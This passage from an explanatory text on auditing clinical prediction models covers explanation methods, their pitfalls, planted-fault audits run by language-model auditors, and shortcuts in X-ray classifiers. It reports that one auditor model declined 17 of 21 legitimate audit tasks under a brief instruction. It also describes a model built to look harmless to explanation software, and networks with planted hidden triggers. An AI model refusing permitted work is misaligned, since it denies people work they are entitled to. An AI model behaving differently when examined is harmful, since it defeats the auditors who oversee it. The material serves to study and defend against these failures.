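TREPAN, a program from the 1990s, builds a decision tree that imitates a whole network. Craven and Shavlik describe it in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*. It works like this:

1. The network labels the training patients, and its predictions replace the true diagnoses.
2. At each branch, TREPAN considers at least 1,000 patients before choosing a test. If too few real ones reach the branch, it invents others who satisfy the earlier tests, and the network labels them too.
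3. A test can be a single condition or a count, such as "at least two of these three findings".
4. TREPAN next extends the branch where the tree disagrees with the network for the largest share of patients.
5. It stops when the branches are nearly uniform or the tree has 15 tests.

For heart disease, with 303 patients and 13 inputs, the network was right for 84.5% of test patients and the extracted tree for 81.8%. A tree that an ordinary program learned directly from the diagnoses was right for 71.0%. The extracted tree agreed with the network 94.1% of the time, a measure called fidelity.

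The tree still reaches a different decision from the network for about 18 of the 303 patients, so it can't explain the network's decisions about them. High overall fidelity can also hide errors in rare groups. If 3% of patients have asthma, a tree that disagrees with the network on every one of them can still agree with it on 97% of patients, so auditors should measure fidelity separately in the groups they are concerned about.

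*Single Tree Approximation* describes a method that uses genetic programming, rather than TREPAN's step-by-step search, to build one tree that imitates a group of neural networks. Since the method needs only predictions, it could also be used for a support vector machine. *Logic minimization and rule extraction for identification of functional sites* lists large numbers of rules and sensitivity to noise among the weaknesses of rule-extraction methods.

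A more direct way to explain a support vector machine is also available in the nomogram, a chart from which a reader adds up points for each input. *Computed tomography-based predictive nomogram for differentiating primary progressive pulmonary tuberculosis* used a linear support vector machine to build one that distinguishes tuberculosis from pneumonia in children. The sum is easy to follow, although some of its inputs are statistics that software computes from a scan.

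Van Belle, Van Calster and colleagues (2016) extended nomograms to nonlinear kernels in *Explaining Support Vector Machines*. They split the model's score into terms for single inputs, terms for pairs of inputs and a remainder, then drew the first two as coloured bars and ignored the remainder. The chart is exact for linear kernels and for polynomial kernels up to the second degree. For a radial kernel, it works only if the remainder is small. In a diabetes dataset with seven inputs, the chart gave every woman the same class as the model. On artificial data in which the two classes formed concentric circles, it matched the model on only 41% of the training points.

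The researchers then trained another model on the circles with a much wider kernel, so that similarity faded more slowly. It also classified every test point correctly, and this time the chart was a good approximation. Developers can therefore often make a support vector machine easier to audit without losing accuracy, by choosing the widest kernel among those that perform equally well. The method requires the support vectors, which are real patients' records, so a developer may have good reason not to share them with an outsider.

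### Patients who could not exist

Shuffling one input across patients breaks its connection with the rest of each record. In *Please Stop Permuting Features*, Hooker and Mentch (2019) give the example of a model that uses both sex and pregnancy as inputs. Shuffling pregnancy produces records of pregnant men. The model was trained on no such patients, so its predictions for them reflect how it extrapolates and reveal little about its predictions for real ones.

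Hooker and Mentch measured how correlation between inputs distorts permutation importance by simulating data in which they knew the true weight of each of ten inputs. Five inputs had the same weight, and two of those five were correlated with each other. When the correlation was 0.9, permutation importance in random forests and neural networks ranked the correlated pair above the other three equally weighted inputs, and often above an input whose true weight was 20% larger. Linear regression kept the correct order because a straight line extrapolates in the same direction everywhere.

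SHAP can have the same fault. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026) explained house-price predictions in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*. One house had a price of 8.8 and a predicted price of 6.0, in thousands of dollars, but its SHAP value for property tax was 448. To calculate that value, the software created versions of the house with predicted prices as low as −1,000. The model was a linear regression with terms for pairs of inputs, and such a model can produce extreme predictions for inputs unlike those in the data. The researchers found much less distortion overall in a neural network and a random forest.

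To fix this, the researchers shuffle only the part of an input that the other inputs cannot predict. Their program first converts every input to a bell-shaped scale, which keeps the new values within the observed range. For creatinine, it would then estimate each patient's value from the rest of the record and exchange only the deviations from those estimates between patients. The researchers prove that the shuffled records follow the original distribution if the correlations between inputs have a form called a Gaussian copula. Records with many yes-or-no inputs may not have this form.

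Restricted shuffling measures the information that only the shuffled input provides. In the simulation, the correct importance of each correlated input fell from 0.167 to 0.033 when the correlation rose from 0 to 0.9. If the record contains two copies of an antibiotic order, restricted shuffling can give both an importance of zero even though the model relies on them. Ordinary shuffling would still expose that reliance, but it creates some impossible patients, so an auditor looking for leaks has reason to run both methods. Removing the suspect inputs and retraining avoids creating such patients, but it requires the training data and shows what a new model would do without those inputs.

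### Models built to deceive

Because LIME and many versions of SHAP test a model on invented patients, a dishonest developer can build a model that detects them. Slack and colleagues did this in 2020, as Kumar and colleagues describe. Their model discriminated illegally when a case looked real, but behaved harmlessly when the combination of values looked artificial. The explanation software tested the model mostly on artificial cases, so its explanation made the model look harmless.

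The same trick could hide a sepsis model's use of antibiotic orders. The best defence is to test the model on real patients, for example by comparing its predictions for pairs who differ only in whether antibiotics were ordered. The trick would also fail against Kamran and colleagues' test of Epic's model, because that test uses only real hospital stays. Restricted shuffling should make the trick harder too, since its invented patients look more like real ones.

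### When explanations disagree

Explanation methods can contradict each other even when a model was not designed to mislead. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists in technology and finance for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. Of these, 21 had often found that methods disagreed about the same prediction, for example about which inputs mattered most or whether an input raised or lowered the result.

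The researchers then compared six methods, including LIME and SHAP, on four non-medical datasets. For a neural network with seven inputs from criminal-justice records, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the inputs in partly opposite orders for multiple defendants. The methods tended to disagree more about neural networks than about logistic regression, and more when there were more inputs. When the researchers showed people conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on, in 86% of responses they either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know how to choose.

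Some disagreement between LIME and SHAP is natural because they measure different things. LIME estimates how the prediction changes as each input varies near the patient's value, while SHAP divides the difference between the patient's prediction and an average prediction among the inputs. An input can account for much of that difference even if small changes to it barely affect the prediction. The auditor can often resolve a practical disagreement by changing the input to another plausible value and checking the new prediction.

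*A Practical Guide Towards Interpreting Time-Series Deep Clinical Predictive Models* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, March 2026) is a benchmark that applies a similar check to medical records. The researchers trained three networks on each of three tasks: predicting diabetic ketoacidosis, death and length of stay, of which only the first is a diagnosis. They removed the inputs that each explanation marked as important and measured how far the predicted probability fell, then did the same with the inputs marked as unimportant. A good explanation produces a large fall in the first case and a small one in the second. For comparison, they also marked inputs at random.

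| Method | Did better than random marking | Needs the network's internals |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 9 of 9 | Yes |
| SHAP | 9 of 9 | No |
| GIM | 7 of 9 | Yes |
| DeepLIFT | 6 of 9 | Yes |
| LIME | 6 of 9 | No |
| Chefer's method | 6 of 6 | Yes |

Integrated Gradients changes a reference patient's data into the real patient's in small steps and adds up each input's effect along the way. It beat SHAP in seven of the nine comparisons. Chefer's method beat Integrated Gradients in four of six comparisons, but it works only on networks with attention, a mechanism that weights parts of the record by their relevance to one another. An outside auditor without the network's weights can use neither method, and for that auditor SHAP is a safer choice than LIME.

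Fan and colleagues call SHAP and LIME computationally infeasible for this work because explaining all 137,778 cases in the mortality task would take an estimated 300 hours with SHAP and 64 with LIME. But an audit rarely needs every case, and at the same rate SHAP would take a little over two hours for 1,000 patients, roughly the sample the researchers used. LIME may have done poorly partly because it was set to make only 200 altered copies of each patient's record. The benchmark removes inputs, which also creates unusual patient records, and this limits its test of every method.

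### Importance is not cause

All these methods describe the associations a model has learned, which may not be causal. SHAP would probably have shown that asthma lowered the pneumonia network's predicted risk of death. That would have described the network correctly, but it would be dangerous to conclude that asthma itself lowers the risk. *Development and validation of interpretable machine learning models*, whose model predicts live births after fertility treatment rather than a diagnosis, similarly warns that a high SHAP value for embryo quality does not prove that improving the embryos would lead to more births.

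Even the direction of an input's apparent effect can mislead. In an example from *cc-Shapley* (2026), a measurement depends both on the condition the model predicts and on whether the person ate a carbohydrate-rich breakfast. Suppose the measurement is blood sugar and the condition is diabetes. A high reading is weaker evidence of diabetes after such a breakfast, so the breakfast receives a negative score. Someone who reads the scores as medical advice might conclude that the breakfast protects against diabetes.

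Some researchers try to correct the credits using a diagram of which variables cause which. *Causal SHAP* (2025) estimates this diagram from the data. In artificial lung-cancer data where coffee had no effect on risk, it gave coffee a credit of zero. In artificial data on cardiovascular disease, the true effect of diet was 0.55. Causal SHAP gave 0.24, while a standard version of SHAP gave −0.55, which has the wrong sign.

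This correction is useful to a researcher studying lung cancer, but it can mislead an auditor. A real model might use coffee drinking as a stand-in for smoking, and it would then make mistakes in a population where the two habits aren't correlated. The auditor needs to see that the model relies on coffee, and a credit of zero would hide that.

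## Testing audits with planted faults

The additive model of pneumonia deaths showed two suspicious patterns that nobody had noticed in the 1990s, and there may be others still unnoticed. Nobody has a complete list of a real classifier's faults, so researchers who try an audit method on one can count the faults it finds but not those it misses.

Researchers can test an audit by deliberately putting faults into a model and giving it to an auditor who doesn't know where they are. The test also needs untouched models, because an auditor who reports every possible problem in every model would otherwise get a perfect score.

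### A blinded test on stroke models

In November 2026, Liu and Yang tested an audit with planted faults (*Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries*, 2026). They used data from the International Stroke Trial, which enrolled 19,435 patients in 36 countries in the 1990s. The models are prognostic, because every patient already had a diagnosis of stroke. Their 25 named inputs were recorded at enrolment and include age, blood pressure, drowsiness and hours since the first symptoms.

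The researchers trained four types of model for each of two outcomes, death within six months and death or dependency at six months. This gave eight clean models with AUCs between 0.789 and 0.794. They then made three faulty copies of each, 24 in all, by adding a function δ to the model's log-odds:

f′(x) = f(x) + δ(x)

Each copy received one of three kinds of fault. The table gives an example of each from models that predict death, and its effect on a patient whose risk was 40% before the change:

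| Kind of fault | Example | Change in log-odds | New predicted risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subgroup with predictions that are too low | Women who have lost half their field of vision | −1.0 | 20% |
| Reversed direction | Drowsiness lowers the risk instead of raising it | About −1.54 | 13% |
| Implausible step | Risk jumps once 24 hours have passed since onset | +1.0 | 64% |

For a reversal, δ is minus twice the input's original effect. Drowsiness raised the log-odds by about 0.77 in the clean model, so subtracting 1.54 makes drowsiness lower them by the same amount. The reversed effect looks much like the asthma rule.

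The auditor was GPT-6 Astra, a large language model from OpenAI. It could run calculations and request predictions for patients it made up, but it had no access to the models' weights or to patient data. Astra was asked to look for problems of these three kinds but wasn't told about planted faults. It audited each of the 32 models three times, and a typical run took 16 minutes.

An early version of the query tool could have unblinded the auditor, because its error messages exposed the layer of code that added the fault. Liu and Yang noticed this before the first run and fixed the problem. They also logged every call to the tool and found no attempt to look inside a model during the audits by query.

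They had also fixed the scoring rules in advance. For example, a reported subgroup counted as a find only if the patients it shared with the planted one made up at least half of all the patients in either group, and the reported error was at least 0.5 in log-odds.

#### What the auditor found

Astra found the planted fault in 69 of 72 runs (96%). It either found the fault in all three runs on a model or missed it in all three, so there are 24 independent cases, and the 95% interval is 80% to 99%. In 68 of the 69 successful runs, Astra listed the planted fault first.

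All three misses were on the same logistic regression, where the fault reversed the effect of visuospatial disorder (trouble perceiving where things are). This was the smallest reversal in the test. The model has a single weight for this input, so the fault changed that weight from about +0.29 to −0.29, and anyone with a list of the weights could have seen a known risk factor with a minus sign. Astra's descriptions of the logistic regressions were nearly exact, so it probably measured the negative effect but did not count it as a problem. That mistake would be understandable, because the model also has an input for a severe stroke syndrome that visuospatial disorder helps to define, and correlated inputs can have unexpected signs even in a sound model.

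Liu and Yang wrote a script that found all 24 faults, also through queries alone. It searched for subgroups defined by up to three conditions, looked for jumps in each partial dependence curve, and checked the average direction of effect of ten established risk factors. The script had an advantage over Astra because Liu and Yang knew the three kinds of fault and gave it the list of risk factors, which Astra had to supply from its own medical knowledge. But a hospital that has written down the expected direction of effect of every input already has such a list, and running a script costs almost nothing.

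#### Results by type of model

Astra also wrote a surrogate model for each audited model. Fidelity here is R², the share of variation in the audited model's log-odds that the surrogate reproduces, so 1 is perfect.

| Audited model | Fidelity of Astra's surrogate | Fidelity of an analyst's surrogate | Faulty copies identified | Problems reported per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.995 | 0.988 | 5 of 6 | 1.5 |
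| Explainable boosting machine | 0.990 | 0.973 | 6 of 6 | 22.5 |
| Boosted trees | 0.977 | 0.948 | 6 of 6 | 19.0 |
| Neural network | 0.941 | 0.925 | 6 of 6 | 4.1 |

The two readable types of model, in the top rows, were easier to describe accurately, but their faults were no easier to find. The only fault missed was in the simplest model. This is the most direct evidence so far on whether readable models are easier to audit, and it gives little support to the claim that they are. However, Astra never saw the weights or curves that make these models readable, so the test measured how well each type can be audited from the outside.

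A faithful surrogate may also be hard to read. Astra's surrogates had a median of 128 terms, compared with 42 for the analyst's, and few clinicians would read through a list of either length.

#### False alarms

Astra reported 1,132 problems, and a program could check 1,089 of them against the audited model. To pass, a reported problem had to have an average effect of at least 0.25 in log-odds or, for a reversal, involve an established risk factor that lowered the predicted risk on average. Reports of the planted fault passed automatically. Liu and Yang had expected at most 10% of the reports to fail, but 60% did.

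They then looked at the 655 failures more closely:

| What the model did | Reports |
|---|---|
| Showed the reported effect, but a smaller one than the check required | 412 |
| Showed it only for some patients | 79 |
| Did not show it | 164 |

Nearly all the reports in the top row described small steps in boosted trees and explainable boosting machines, which are both built from steps. The median step was 0.15, which would move a risk of 20% to 22.5%. Liu and Yang chose these categories after seeing the results. The top category has no minimum step size, so some of its steps are too small to matter.

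Explainable boosting machines drew the most reports per run, about five times as many as neural networks, so a readable model can create more work for an auditor than a black box. Logistic regressions, whose curves are smooth, drew the fewest, so smoothness seems to matter more than readability. A developer could probably avoid many of these reports by smoothing an additive model's curves before the audit, but this could also smooth away a real fault, such as the narrow drop at 332 in the intensive-care data.

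The order of the list was a good guide only when the model had a planted fault. In 21 of the 24 runs on clean models, Astra reported at least one problem. The problem at the top of the list passed the check in 6 of those runs, and in 11 the model did not show the problem at all. Every report therefore needs to be checked on the model before a clinician spends time on it. A program can do this by querying the model, without data on patient outcomes.

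#### Surprises that did not last

Liu and Yang also asked Astra to find medically unexpected relationships in each model. It reported 601 in the clean models. Of these, 11% held in patients who joined the trial later, compared with 6% of randomly chosen pairs of inputs. A simple regression scan of the training data produced a shorter list, of which 28% held. After the researchers filtered both lists with a check on the training data, the rates were about the same, 33% and 30%.

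Most of these relationships were probably noise that the models had learned and that Astra had described correctly. An unexpected curve in a classifier is a reason to check the data, but it seldom reveals anything new about the disease.

### Access to weights and access to queries

A vendor may let a hospital query a model but refuse to share its weights, so it matters how much the weights would add to an audit. *Computation, not weight access* (Liu and Yang, 2026) compared query access with weight access, using neural networks trained on simulated patients with bleeding around the brain. The networks predicted death within a month, again a prognostic task. Some contained a planted relationship, such as a risk that rose only when two laboratory values were both high.

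Another network had learned from faulty labels. The researchers had lowered the recorded risk of death for women farmers over 65, to imitate deaths that go unrecorded when families take dying patients home. This made the network's log-odds for these women 1.60 too low. The table shows how often Astra found the planted relationships in networks with 3,457 weights, how often it found the mislabelled group, and how often it raised a false alarm on a network trained on correct labels:

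| What Astra received | Planted relationship found | Mislabelled group found | False alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights, no calculator | 4 of 6 runs | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Weights and a calculator | 6 of 6 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Predictions and a calculator | 6 of 6 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

With the calculator, Astra did equally well on networks of up to 38,401 weights whether or not it could see the weights. Liu and Yang got a similar result in the later stroke study, where fidelity was 0.951 with the weights and 0.947 without, but they tested access to weights on only two of the study's neural networks.

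The wording of the instructions also made a large difference. Astra declined 17 of 21 audit and repair tasks when it had a one-sentence system instruction and no calculator, often because the question left a choice open, such as which patients to compare the group with. It stopped declining when a longer instruction told it to make such choices itself and state them. Anyone who uses a language model as an auditor should therefore keep the exact instructions with the results.

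Nusrat and Nusrat (2026), in *Weight-space programming for auditing clinical decision networks*, gave a language model the networks' weights but no calculation tools. The networks decide whether a radiotherapy plan for head-and-neck cancer can go to automated planning or needs a physicist, according to four written rules about eight inputs; they do not diagnose or predict outcomes. The researchers planted the faults through the training data. In 12 networks, one rule had applied during training only when another did too, so the network could ignore the first rule without making a mistake, which is how shortcuts arise. Three networks had learned a dose limit that was off by 3 gray (the unit of radiation dose), and three had a hidden trigger, a narrow range of tumour volumes in which the network let through requests that it should have stopped.

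Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 named the broken rule in 16 of the 18 faulty networks, including all 15 with an ignored rule or a shifted limit but only one of the three with a trigger. It had more trouble with the five healthy networks. It cleared two without help, called a third healthy only when the researchers cut its reasoning short and demanded an answer, raised a false alarm on another, and never reached a verdict on the last. An auditor that can't recognise a healthy model is of limited use to a hospital deciding whether to deploy one.

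Finding these faults did not require the weights either. Using at most 150 test requests instead, the same language model found the fault in all five networks it received that had an ignored rule or a shifted limit, taking two to three minutes for each. Reading the weights took up to tens of minutes. Running every network on about 400,000 requests and comparing its decisions with the written rules separated the faulty networks from the healthy ones in less than a second. This last method has no equivalent in diagnosis, because nobody can write down the right answer for every possible patient.

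Opus edited the weights to correct each fault it had found, typically changing three of the network's 433 numbers. Some repairs used numbers so large that they failed in the lower-precision arithmetic often used for speed. The network then sent every request, including the dangerous ones, to automated planning.

Nusrat and Nusrat also came across a fault they had not planted. Their four pilot networks let through about a quarter of the requests whose only problem was a missing anatomical structure. Opus found the planted fault in each network but missed this one, so an auditor with a high detection rate for planted faults can still miss others.

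These results bear on how much access AI auditors need. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that query access is the minimum, since it provides concrete evidence of how the system actually behaves. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) argues for fuller access, since weights allow stronger attacks and more thorough interpretation, while documents and data let auditors examine how a system was developed. For small clinical models, the 2026 tests favour queries over weights, but they don't weaken the case for documents, because auditors can't learn from queries that a hospital records an antibiotic order only after a doctor suspects sepsis.

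### How far the results reach

An auditor who has been told what kinds of fault to look for can find large ones in a classifier with a few dozen named inputs by querying it instead of reading it. Smaller faults may well go unnoticed, since the only one missed in the stroke study was the smallest reversal. None of these studies planted target leakage, and the stroke models could hardly have contained it, because staff recorded all 25 inputs before the outcome.

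None of them covered images, where an auditor cannot change one named input at a time. *An autonomous agent for auditing and improving the reliability of clinical AI* (Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) describes a language-model agent that audits image classifiers by altering the lighting, zoom or colour of test images. A modest change in brightness lowered one melanoma classifier's sensitivity from 0.59 to 0.47. Such tests measure how fragile a classifier is, but not whether it relies on a particular shortcut.

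The tests also didn't compare people who read a model with people who query one. In the closest study, *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues built six common problems into census data on income and gave 11 data scientists either an additive model or boosted trees with SHAP. On average, the participants noticed 2.5 of the problems. For one problem, the researchers replaced some ages with the average, 38, which made the predictions spike at that age. Only four participants questioned the spike. Another, looking at the additive model's curve, commented, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense."

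Eleven people are too few to compare the two tools, but in a follow-up survey of 197 data scientists, those with the additive model read the charts more accurately. They were also more sceptical of the model when the researchers had deliberately scrambled the charts. But few people in either group voiced suspicion, and most thought the model was ready for use. In *An Evaluation of the Doctor-Interpretability of Generalized Additive Models with Interactions*, doctors correctly judged 83% of statements about curves from additive models, though understanding a curve is easier than noticing that it is wrong.

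Showing people a model's weights can make them less alert to its errors. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) asked laypeople to estimate apartment prices with a model's help. The model priced a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms far too high, and people who could see its weights corrected this less than people who saw only its predictions. The difference essentially disappeared when the researchers added a note about the odd layout. People who saw the weights also corrected such errors better than in the earlier test when they first made their own estimates. This fits the advice to write down the expected effect of each input before looking at the model.

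### Planting faults in one's own audit

A hospital or developer can run a small version of these tests before relying on an audit method. The steps below adapt Liu and Yang's protocol:

1. Choose faults that would matter for this classifier. For a sepsis model, they might include a reversed effect of heart rate, predictions that are too low for patients over 80 with kidney disease, and a leaked antibiotic order. Vary their size, down to the smallest that would change a treatment decision.

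2. Plant each fault in a separate copy, and put two faults in a few copies to see whether the auditor stops after finding one. If the auditor will only query the model, adding δ to the log-odds is enough. If the auditor will read it, change the weight or curve itself, because a correction added afterwards won't appear there. Leaks and shortcuts require altered training data and a new round of training.

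3. Confirm that the fault is present by comparing predictions before and after for the patients it should affect. Training can blur a fault. In one of Nusrat and Nusrat's networks, the hidden trigger worked almost only when no part of the jawbone lay in the target area.

4. Mix in several clean copies, give all the copies random names, and leave the key with someone who takes no part in the audit. Check that faulty and clean copies return predictions and error messages in the same form.

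5. Write down what will count as finding each fault, and how large any other reported effect must be to count as a problem. Base that size on the clinical threshold, so that tiny steps don't fill the list.

6. Give the auditors the same information and time they would have for a real classifier, and leave at least one kind of fault unannounced. To compare reading with querying, assign auditors at random to one or the other and give both groups the same faults.

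7. Count the finds by kind and size, and check every other report on the model. Small tests leave a lot of uncertainty: an auditor who finds ten faults out of ten could still have a true detection rate of only 72%.

8. Audit the real classifier with the same method, and interpret the result in light of the misses. If the auditor overlooked every reversal smaller than 0.3 in log-odds, a clean result is no evidence that the classifier is free of reversals that small.

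## Finding shortcuts in image classifiers

The planted-fault tests used classifiers with a few dozen named inputs, but even a chest X-ray shrunk to 224 by 224 pixels gives an image classifier 50,176 inputs, each the brightness of one pixel. The same pixel can show a rib in one patient and lung in the next, so no clinician could say whether a brighter pixel should raise or lower the prediction.

Auditors test signals, which are patterns formed by many pixels, such as a tube, a letter in the corner or the grain of a particular scanner. For most tests they have to think of a signal first, and shortcuts researchers have already found are a good source of ideas.

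### Documented shortcuts

For *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) collected 158,323 chest X-rays from three US hospital systems. The share labelled pneumonia was 34.2% at Mount Sinai, 1.2% at the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 1.0% in Indiana. Most of Mount Sinai's X-rays came from portable machines, which staff use for inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department.

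A network trained to detect pneumonia on X-rays from Mount Sinai and NIH had an AUC of 0.931 on new patients from the two systems combined. Its AUC was 0.805 within Mount Sinai, 0.733 within NIH, and 0.815 in Indiana. AUC is the share of pairs, each with one patient who has pneumonia and one who doesn't, that the network ranks correctly. The combined figure is higher because about three quarters of its pairs compare a Mount Sinai patient who has pneumonia with an NIH patient who doesn't, and a network can rank those correctly by recognising the hospital. Ranking patients by hospital alone, without using the images, gave an AUC of 0.861.

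The researchers then created the shortcut on purpose. They drew sets of 20,000 patients, half from each system, and kept the overall pneumonia rate at 5% while changing how the cases were divided:

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at NIH | AUC on new patients from both | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
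| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

As the hospital an image came from became a stronger predictor of the diagnosis, the network performed better on images from the hospitals it was trained on and worse on images from Indiana. The Indiana figures are imprecise because only 39 patients there had pneumonia, but the pattern is consistent.

Early COVID-19 classifiers had an even stronger shortcut. Their developers took X-rays of infected patients from one source and X-rays of everyone else from another, so a classifier could use any difference between the sources to identify infected patients. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) rebuilt such a classifier using negative X-rays from NIH and 408 positive X-rays from figures in scientific papers and other online sources. It did well on new images from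 the same sources but lost half of its performance on X-rays from Spain. Networks trained on the Spanish X-rays also did much worse on images from elsewhere, although both their positive and negative images came from the Valencia region.

In a pneumothorax, air collects between the lung and the chest wall, and doctors often treat it by inserting a drain. Most of the pneumothorax X-rays examined in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019) already showed a drain, and the classifier did far worse on those without one. Like the antibiotic order in the sepsis example, a drain is there only after a doctor has acted.

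Image classifiers can predict some traits that have nothing to do with the image. Popular Science's *AI thought knee X-rays could tell if you drink beer* reports that researchers at Dartmouth Health used more than 25,000 knee X-rays to predict whether patients avoided beer or refried beans. Health Imaging's *How AI 'cheating' could impact algorithm reliability* gives the AUCs as 0.73 for beer and 0.63 for beans. In Dartmouth Health's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer*, the researchers attribute these results to networks exploiting differences in equipment and markers of the clinical site. In related work, *Algorithmic shortcutting in medical image analysis* (Koback, Hill and colleagues, 2024) used X-rays to identify the clinical centre where they were taken, with more than 95% accuracy. If people near one centre drink less beer, a network that recognises the centre can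 better predict who avoids beer. An AUC of 0.63 is modest, but someone might have reported it as a discovery if a link between the trait and the knee had been medically plausible.

### Testing at another hospital

External validation is a good first test because the auditor doesn't need to suspect a particular signal. As the pneumonia study shows, the auditor should calculate the AUC within each hospital as well as for all of them together. It also helps to choose a hospital where the link between signal and diagnosis probably differs, such as one that uses the same machine for all its patients.

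Performance can also fall for reasons other than shortcuts. The Spanish COVID-19 labels came from laboratory tests, so some infected patients may have had nothing visible in their lungs. DeGrave and colleagues therefore repeated the test, counting an X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of the disease. The performance gap remained, and simpler models did no better.

Good results at a new hospital can also mislead if the same shortcut works there. This is likely with chest drains, because doctors everywhere use them to treat a pneumothorax. DeGrave and colleagues also found that networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam through the chest in images from hospitals outside their training data. If infected patients are more often men at both the training hospital and the new one, a classifier can use sex as a shortcut at both. The researchers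 concluded that only a minority of their classifiers' performance came from genuine signs of COVID-19.

Small samples are another reason for caution. The pneumonia network trained only on NIH X-rays scored 0.750 at NIH and only slightly lower, 0.725, in Indiana, but the Indiana figure could plausibly have been anywhere from 0.644 to 0.807. At Mount Sinai, which had far more cases, the network scored 0.695.

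### Splitting patients by the suspected signal

Once auditors suspect a signal, they can measure performance separately for patients with and without it. Here is an invented example for a pneumothorax classifier and 1,000 patients:

| Patients | Pneumothorax, correctly flagged | No pneumothorax, correctly not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| With a drain | 152 of 160 (95%) | 8 of 20 (40%) |
| Without a drain | 16 of 40 (40%) | 741 of 780 (95%) |
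| All | 168 of 200 (84%) | 749 of 800 (94%) |

The classifier has a sensitivity of 84% overall but 40% for patients without a drain, and those are the patients for whom an emergency doctor needs it.

Low sensitivity in this group doesn't prove that the classifier relies on drains, because doctors often leave a small pneumothorax undrained, and small ones are harder to detect. The last column is better evidence, since 12 of the 20 patients who had a drain for another reason, such as fluid around the lung, received a false alarm. The auditor can also compare patients whose pneumothoraces are similar in size.

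These percentages depend on the threshold, so the auditor should also compare predicted probabilities with observed frequencies in each group. In *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026), the classifier's probabilities were too high for patients with a drain and too low for those without.

*Slicing Through Bias* (2024) re-examined a known gap between men and women in how well classifiers detect pneumothorax. The gap was significant when chest drains appeared at their natural rates in each sex, but not when the researchers made those rates equal, so drains probably caused much of it. An auditor who split the patients only by sex would have found the gap but not this likely cause.

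Splitting the images by a signal also requires labels showing which images contain it. The public NIH collection had drain labels only for X-rays with a pneumothorax, so someone had to check the other images for drains before the last column of the table could be filled in.

### Predicting the hospital from the image

An auditor can also train a second network to predict the suspected signal. Zech and colleagues' network identified the hospital system for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai test images. Another network identified the department within Mount Sinai for all 6,254 test X-rays. The researchers learned why only when they looked at the images. The emergency department used machines from a different manufacturer, and its images were stored with light and dark reversed.

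*Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes "detective" networks that each respond to only one image property, such as sharpness. If a detective can distinguish X-rays of patients with COVID-19 from X-rays of patients without it, that property is a possible shortcut. The method revealed shortcuts in sharpness and contrast in COVIDx, a widely available collection assembled by computer scientists, but not in three collections curated by medical professionals.

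This test can reveal signals that people cannot see. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) points out that networks can predict a patient's race from several kinds of medical image in which experts notice no sign of it.

But the test only shows that a signal is available. In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) distinguish the information a network encodes from the information its answer depends on. Almost any X-ray reveals something about the hospital that took it, so auditors who treated every predictable signal as a fault would reject every classifier.

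### Covering or swapping the signal

An auditor can test whether a classifier uses a signal by changing the signal and running the classifier again. DeGrave and colleagues did this with laterality markers, the letters that show left or right on an X-ray, after heat maps suggested that the classifier used them. When they swapped the markers between a COVID-positive and a COVID-negative X-ray, the predicted log-odds of COVID-19 fell by 5.63 for the positive X-ray and rose by 13.85 for the negative one. A fall of 5.63 would reduce a probability of 99% to 26%.

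To check whether the classifier would react to any pasted patch, they also swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. None lowered the first prediction as much, and only four raised the second as much. In another test, moving the shoulders to the top of a negative X-ray, where they tended to be in positive ones, raised the log-odds by 6.57.

The reverse test is to cover the diseased organ. If a pneumonia classifier still does well when the lungs are hidden, it must be using other parts of the image, unless the outline of the mask reveals the diagnosis. *Mask of Truth* reports strong evidence of shortcuts in chest X-rays from tests of this kind, but no sign of one in the AUCs for glaucoma detection. Covering regions cannot expose a shortcut that lies in the same place as the disease, since the classifier may be using a feature in the relevant part of the eye that isn't a sign of glaucoma.

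Some signals are also too widespread to cover. When Zech and colleagues divided NIH X-rays into 49 regions, an average of 36 were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty, so hiding the marker in the corner would have achieved little. Similarly, when the Dartmouth researchers blocked one shortcut during training, the network learned another that it had not previously used.

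### Editing images

Image generators allow subtler changes. DeGrave and colleagues trained a pair of networks to turn COVID-19-negative X-rays into convincing positive ones and vice versa. The networks made the lungs more or less opaque, as a radiologist would expect, but they also added or removed markers and changed the borders of the image. The classifiers reliably gave the edited images the opposite diagnosis from the originals.

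In *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers* (2023), DeGrave and other colleagues later applied this approach to five classifiers that distinguish melanomas from lesions that resemble them. For each classifier, a generator altered images in ways that changed its predictions, and dermatologists described the alterations. The classifiers relied partly on pigment patterns that dermatologists also use, and partly on the texture of the surrounding skin and the colour balance of the picture. Nobody had to name these signals in advance, but the method can reveal only changes that the generator can draw and a dermatologist can recognise. *Counterfactual Diffusion Models Provide Interpretable Explanations of Artificial Intelligence Models in Pathology* describes a similar tool for slides of cancer tissue.

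#### How RoentMod edits an X-ray

RoentMod, a free program, adds one chosen finding to a real chest X-ray. Cooke, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *RoentMod*, built it by combining two existing image generators, without any further training. It works in four steps:

1. An encoder compresses the X-ray into a smaller grid of numbers.
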